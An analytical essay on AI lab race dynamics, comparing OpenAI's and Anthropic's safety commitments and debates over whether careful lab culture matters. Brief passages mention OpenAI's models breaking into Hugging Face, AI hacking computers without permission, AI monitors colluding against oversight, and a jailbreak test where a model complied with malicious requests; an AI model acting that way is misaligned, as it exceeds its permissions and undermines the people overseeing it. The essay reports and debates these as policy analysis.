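In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would work out the details in individual agreements, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

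Read literally, this trigger is arguably close to being met, but OpenAI would decide whether the other project was near AGI, ahead of OpenAI and careful enough to deserve help. Its leaders would also have to explain to investors why they were giving chips and staff to a competitor. OpenAI didn't invoke the promise in early 2026, when most insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead.

The promise is least useful in a close race, which it was meant to prevent. If two labs each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, neither is clearly going to be first, so each can wait for the other to pull ahead, and both will keep competing until then.

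The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI added this clause in April 2025, and the original 2023 framework had no similar clause.

This clause could take effect much more easily than the charter's promise, because it needs only one careless release. The most likely trigger may be a powerful open-weight model, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. But a rival wouldn't trigger the clause by using a dangerous model only in-house, however recklessly. OpenAI again decides whether the clause applies, though it has to announce the change, which gives critics a chance to object.

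The clause is less alarming if two evenly matched labs both have it. Each would have to stay more protective than the other, so neither could use the other as an excuse to keep cutting safeguards. The danger comes from a third company with no such rule, because both careful labs could then lower their safeguards to just above its standard.

In August 2026 OpenAI relied on a different part of the same framework, which requires precautions at the critical level during development, whatever rivals are doing. It has since said it will revise the framework to cover both training and release more fully. It will matter a great deal whether the new version keeps both rules, because they have opposite implications for a lab that finds something dangerous while a competitor is catching up.

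### When Anthropic's policy requires a delay

The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This promise did not depend on rivals. The current version, 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, makes delay depend on Anthropic's position in the race and its competitors' behaviour. These conditions apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

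| Anthropic's situation | Its commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
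| At least one such competitor has not contained the risk, or Anthropic can't tell | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and probably describes the present. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" after it announced in November that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based that announcement on what it expected of future models, so it may well be about to have a highly capable one. But it doesn't have clear evidence that OpenAI is far from building something similar. The joint cryptography statement suggests that OpenAI is close, since both companies' unreleased models were good enough to make similar discoveries.

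Even if Anthropic had a lead, clear evidence of it would be hard to get, because competitors don't reveal their best models. A rival that is far behind can therefore release Anthropic from its commitment by keeping its models secret. The policy also doesn't define "soon" or "significant", so leaders who don't want to wait could interpret both words in ways that let them proceed.

Suppose Anthropic knows it is five months ahead and treats any lead above one month as significant. Under the new rule, if it can't contain the risk, it must delay for about four months. It may then continue even if the risk is just as bad as before. Under the 2025 promise, it would have had to wait until the problem was solved. If its lead were only two weeks, the new rule would require no delay, although OpenAI paused some of its training for that long in August.

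This limit fits Anthropic's view of its own importance. Calvin criticised the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei agreed could have been handled better. If the comment is right, the world loses a responsible leader when Anthropic delays long enough to lose the lead, but if it is wrong, the policy gives up the longest and most valuable delays to protect the company's position.

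Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions said it might if other developers weren't making similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people a different impression. A commenter on the essay replied that the old text stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change. They can both be right, because a promise that a company can rewrite is weak, but the company still has to rewrite it in public before breaking it.

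Anthropic revised the policy again in April 2026, adding that it may pause even when none of the situations in the policy applies. It now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This allows its leaders to pause but doesn't require them to. In July it clarified that it wouldn't count the research threshold as met if AI were speeding up its work dramatically while overall progress stayed constant or slowed. A lab could then rely heavily on AI to do its research without having a "highly capable" model under the policy, so the commitments to delay wouldn't apply.

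The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision about whether the risk is acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission. Outside reviewers can publish their criticisms but can't block the decision. Until July, every employee with regular clearance could read the full risk report. Now Anthropic promises to show it to at least 200 people, which is still enough to make a dishonest report hard to hide, although most staff will see a redacted version.

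### Level labs with the same policy

If OpenAI adopted Anthropic's conditions word for word, and the two labs were equally advanced and equally careful, neither would have a lead, so the commitment in the table's first row would have no effect. The commitment in the second row could make both labs wait, but only if each had strong evidence that the other had contained the risk. Without that evidence, both could keep going even though they would prefer to stop.

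Such a promise is therefore worth more if labs can inspect one another or trust someone else to do it. Amodei wants every leading company to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some, and he says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the government and AI companies, recommends similar steps. If the same experts worked inside both labs, they could tell each lab whether the other's safeguards were real without revealing how the other's models worked.

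The experts would also need access to every other company close to building such a model. Anthropic's commitment refers to all competitors, so if even one lab that was nearly as advanced refused to let the experts in, both careful labs would be free to continue.

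## How do beliefs about leads and takeoff shape views on the value of lab culture?

OpenAI grew out of a fear that one company would build human-level AI well before the others. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, the year before. Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. (The emails became public when Musk later sued the company.) If they had expected a dozen companies to build human-level AI at about the same time, they would have had much less reason to care that Google was one of them.

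The founders soon had the same worry about one another. In 2017 Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, replied that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They said it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk left OpenAI's board the next year and started xAI in 2023. By then, other people had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they hoped would be more careful. Each of these labs added a competitor, so the fear of a single winner helped create the close race of 2026.

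Someone who fears only that the wrong people will lead can try to help better people lead. That doesn't help someone who fears any company being alone in the lead. Most current disagreements about lab culture start from this difference.

### A careful company in front

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that many groups can build powerful AI and that the danger depends mostly on how they do it. In his November essay, he argues that AI development does not carry a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks a careful company can make its own AI safer and also lead its rivals to do the same, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

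Amodei's best example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz likes the method but warns that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice to get the job, so the other companies may get a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

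This strategy doesn't require Anthropic to dominate its rivals, and Amodei says it works to some extent even if Anthropic is behind, though less powerfully. But rivals need time to copy good practices, and he thinks time is getting short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

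He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. His view of culture therefore depends on alignment being hard enough that carelessness is dangerous but easy enough that careful people can solve it fairly soon.

Under what Mowshowitz calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, good engineering and moderate caution are enough. He thinks this theory is the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy. If it is right, it makes sense to run a company that is better at both. If it is wrong, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards a safety standard that is still far too low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes the company's safety culture as relatively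 strong but probably inadequate.

### Democratic countries in front

Anthropic's *2028* is about which countries should lead in AI. Anthropic argues that the political system under which people build the most capable AI will shape the rules for using it. An authoritarian government normally needs many people to watch and punish its citizens, but AI could do that work instead. If a Chinese lab had built something like Claude Mythos before an American one, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against other countries' computer systems.

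The company expects a lead in chips to grow into a lead in AI, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also thinks Chinese labs have stayed close partly by getting around export controls and training on American models' answers. A government that stopped both might turn a lead of several months into one of 12 to 24 months.

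Anthropic, however, describes the competition as a continuing contest with no final winner. A long national lead would still make lab culture more useful by easing the pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic also thinks Chinese experts and officials would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States were far ahead.

There is some evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. By 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test using a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. These figures are mostly about misuse and don't show that American labs can keep a superintelligent system under control. They were also chosen by an American company with a great deal to gain from export controls.

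The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, shares much of Anthropic's concern about China but thinks the lead would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that people need many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. A 24-month lead could in principle cover Amodei's extra year or two, but not ten years. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

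### Several companies under one ceiling

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, forecasts that without government intervention, takeoff will be fast and superintelligence will arrive in 2030. A fast takeoff could make the leader overwhelmingly powerful, so someone who expects one might care most about who leads. But the plan *AI 2040* recommends would prevent any company, careful or not, from getting far ahead.

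Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how this would work. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba would continue to train and sell AI, but under a shared limit on its capability. The two governments would raise the limit at the same time, and everyone in the world could use the resulting AI.

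The plan is partly a response to the danger of oligarchy, which better alignment wouldn't remove and might increase by making AI obey its owners more reliably. With several companies at the same level, customers and governments could go elsewhere, and AI from one company or country could watch for bad behaviour by AI from another. (This protection would be weaker if the systems shared the same flaws or learned to cooperate against their monitors.)

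A shared limit removes most of the advantage of being ahead. A lab that found a better training method couldn't use it to build a system above the limit, so its culture couldn't determine what happened above that level. Its culture would still affect how honestly it reported problems and how well it followed the rules, but inspectors could check both. The plan relies on verification because it assumes neither country would trust the other.

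The AI Futures Project expects China to agree to an enforced tie partly because China is behind and would benefit from one. Both it and Anthropic therefore think an American lead could help in negotiations, but Anthropic wants to keep the lead, while the AI Futures Project would give it up in exchange for an agreement.

The plan has some obvious difficulties. It assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. Its writers expect inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, though they calculate that a secret project with those chips would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion. They also expect an agreement to collapse eventually, which is one reason they don't want to wait fifty years. If it collapsed early, the leading company's culture could matter a great deal. The same group has written a roadmap for a responsible company in that position.

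### No lab careful enough

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if nobody knows how to align superintelligence, a conscientious lab that builds it will kill everyone, just as a reckless one would. This holds even if the conscientious lab runs better tests and its staff has more misgivings about the decision.

Several people who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement had similar views. One put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 98% if the leading labs continued roughly as they have. Another thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted a long halt to make people more intelligent first. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, replied that a halt of several decades was a serious proposal and might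 be better than his own plan.

Some supporters of a halt worry less about one lab's lead than about knowledge spreading. The commenter who gave the 98% figure feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that happened, inspecting data centres wouldn't help much, and a responsible leading lab could do little about thousands of other people using the same method. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers publish, but Kokotajlo worried that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

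Lab culture still has some value in this view, because a company that took the danger seriously could tell governments what it had found and support a ban on its own work. That use of a careful culture is very different from building AI more carefully than a rival would.

### Slow diffusion

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give individual labs much less importance because they expect AI's effects to spread slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that a new ability developed in a lab has little effect until businesses redesign their work around it, employees learn to use it and regulators decide where to allow it. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, even though the motors were clearly useful.

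If AI spreads that slowly, a few months' lead gives nobody control over the future, because rivals can copy the technology long before most of the economy has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because a request for a persuasive email might come from a salesperson or a fraudster. They would rather strengthen the systems around the model, such as email filters and software security, than rely on one company's restraint. They warn that keeping advanced AI in a few trusted companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

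Their argument is strongest for the uses of AI that require other people's cooperation. A hospital can refuse to adopt a diagnostic system for years, but an AI can hack its computers without permission. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face this way last summer. A lab can also use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Slow diffusion therefore makes economic dominance less likely, but it protects much less against cyberattacks or a software intelligence explosion.

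### Where the disagreements come from

| Position | Main supporters here | Lead and speed | Alignment | Value of one lab's culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful company should lead | Amodei | Close race, rapid acceleration | Solvable with care and some extra time | High, largely through its influence on rivals |
| Democracies should lead | Anthropic | A lead in chips grows into a lead in AI | Careful developers can manage it | Higher when the country has a long lead |
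| Companies should share a ceiling | AI Futures Project | Fast takeoff unless governments act | Probably needs many years | A fallback if an agreement fails |
| Everyone should stop | Yudkowsky and Soares | Any developer of superintelligence is dangerous | Far beyond present knowledge | Very little, except to help bring about a halt |
| Society should adapt | Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow diffusion, no decisive lead | Safety depends mostly on use | Modest, as with other technologies |

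A simple model helps to separate these beliefs. Suppose that whichever lab first builds superintelligence determines what happens to everyone. Without a careful lab in the race, a rival gets there first and has a chance *r* of causing a catastrophe. If the careful lab joins, it has a chance *q* of finishing first and a chance *c* of causing a catastrophe if it does. Its presence also makes everyone hurry, which adds *a* to the winner's risk, whoever wins. The careful lab then reduces the total risk only if

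a < q × (r − c)

Suppose the careful lab and its rival are equally likely to win the race, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if the careful lab wins and a 30% chance if the rival does. The careful lab can add up to ten percentage points of risk by speeding up the race and still leave the world no worse off than if it had not competed. That limit falls to 2.5 points if alignment is so hard that the two risks are 90% and 95%, and to half a point if alignment is so easy that they are 1% and 2%. A better culture is most valuable between these extremes, where care makes a large difference to whether the AI is safe.

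Amodei and Yudkowsky both think AI could become superhuman soon, but they disagree mainly about alignment. Amodei expects a careful lab to have a much lower risk than a careless one, while Yudkowsky does not. Lifland disagrees with Amodei partly about how long alignment will take, which determines whether an American lead would be long enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the model's first assumption, that the first lab to build superintelligence determines what happens to everyone. To accept it, they would have to see a leading company gain lasting power much faster than its technology spread through the economy. Evidence about alignment wouldn't change their view.

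The fear of oligarchy in *AI 2040* is mostly about trust. Suppose there is a further 20% chance that the leaders of whichever company won would seize power. The difference between *r* and *c* would stay the same, so the careful lab would still be preferable to its rival. But both companies would be much more dangerous, which would make an agreement that kept either from winning alone more attractive. The model only compares the careful lab with its rival, so it doesn't show whether anyone should accept a win by either.

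### Where should careful people work?

Researchers at leading labs have to use these beliefs to decide whether to stay in their jobs. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Revkin (2026) published his statement in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

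According to Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but that pressure to race forces a company to cut corners. He also left two months before his shares vested. That makes it easier to believe he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is right.

If Coxon is right, Anthropic has a better culture than OpenAI but not enough freedom to act on it fully. He wanted American labs to agree on a slower pace, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. If a company only hired more people who shared his worries, it would still face the same rivals.

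David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, announced in October, was more directly about culture. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of the company's launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing products, finding problems and improving safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". Those failures become more serious as AI becomes more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wants labs to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

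A lab can sensibly use trial and error to improve a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but it can't learn from a catastrophe it doesn't survive. If Robinson is right, OpenAI could become safer by changing how its own staff work, at least where it has time. His resignation is therefore better evidence than Coxon's that lab culture matters. Neither resignation shows how many months of extra caution OpenAI has time for.

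Others at Anthropic who agree about the danger have stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that companies keep building AI partly because they fear less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

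People who stay can see models that outsiders can't, stop some bad decisions and influence the AI itself. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). If AI systems do most of a lab's work after the handoff, the people who shape those systems' values now may have more influence than they would by arguing with an executive later. Staying is also more useful at a lab with few other careful people, as Buck Shlegeris argued in his case for having even ten of them inside an irresponsible company.

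On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but argued that safety work inside the labs wasn't slowing the race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with the labs' main goal of shipping the next model. He rejected each American company's claim that it alone would deploy AI morally, and thought no company or country was ready to build AI safely.

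Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design and won't scheme. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His advice is more persuasive if takeoff is slow enough for LawZero to finish its work and for others to adopt it. If a leading lab handed off to its AI next year, a safer design that arrived in 2030 would come too late. Bengio wrote that organisations like his lack time and people. He hopes departures from labs will help with both, but a lab can replace a single researcher quickly.

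Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. If all of them left together, some projects might stall, but their employers would also lose many of the people most likely to object when something went wrong, and the remaining staff might be happier to go faster.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton's compromise was to leave Anthropic for METR, arguing that competition makes every lab underinvest in safety and that the public can't demand restraint while it can't see inside the labs. An outside evaluator with good access might notice a secret intelligence explosion. Someone at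 a university or a separate nonprofit would find this very hard. But evaluators can't stop a training run themselves, so leaving a lab for an evaluator makes most sense if governments or the public would act on what evaluators found.

Leaving a lab can also change public opinion. Antonin reports that Coxon's resignation had more than 115 million views and led lawmakers to call for regulation. This is an advantage over quiet work inside a lab, though the effect weakens with each resignation and is greatest while there is still time to pass a law.

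### The charge of motivated reasoning

Every leading lab can justify trying to lead by arguing that the leader's values will decide everything. At most one of them can be the most careful, so at least some must be wrong about themselves. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic might make this mistake even if its staff are sincere. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026.

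Zarkesh argues that employees who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can therefore justify weakening a safety principle that would slow the company down. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Each step might have been reasonable given what people knew at the time, but all of them helped Anthropic compete. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it was to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

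The argument also gives people a reason to think badly of their rivals. In the earlier model, a careful lab with a 10% risk could add up to ten percentage points of danger by joining the race if its rival's risk was 30%. If the rival's risk was really 15%, the limit would be only 2.5 points. Overestimating the rival's risk by a factor of two would therefore let the lab allow itself four times as much acceleration. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to make this error, because a more charitable view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's own pace harder to defend.

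The incentive is also personal. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work done for altruistic reasons might have made the world worse, and didn't appreciate the extent of this bias until after leaving. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved. Both accounts show that intelligent, well-meaning people can make this sort of error for a long time, though they don't show that the people still at Anthropic are mistaken.

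One reply is that Anthropic may be right about its rivals, and the Hugging Face attack gives some reason to worry about OpenAI. Critics have incentives too. Someone who resigned from a well-paid job would like to believe that was the right choice, and Bengio needs researchers for LawZero. Since both sides have incentives, pointing them out isn't enough to refute either side's argument.

Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He promises to stop if nobody can build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him of this, so the promise is hard to test.

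The size of a sacrifice also depends on what one measures. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic has also agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland expects that doing this throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These delays are short for a company that thinks an extra year or two might be enormously valuable. But Anthropic is acting alone, and a much longer delay might just put OpenAI in front.

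A lab can reduce the bias by letting people with nothing to gain judge how careful its rivals are. It could also revise its view when a rival gives up an advantage to cooperate. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text. Labs normally guard these numbers closely. Zarkesh sees this as a serious offer to help set a shared pace for AI development, but notes that a limit based on this measure might suit OpenAI. The measure is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

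Any other measure would have its own faults and favour some labs over others, so Anthropic will always be able to find reasonable objections to an agreement that would make it lose its position. Zarkesh fears that even people inside the company may be unable to tell whether they object because the agreement is bad or because it would hurt Anthropic.
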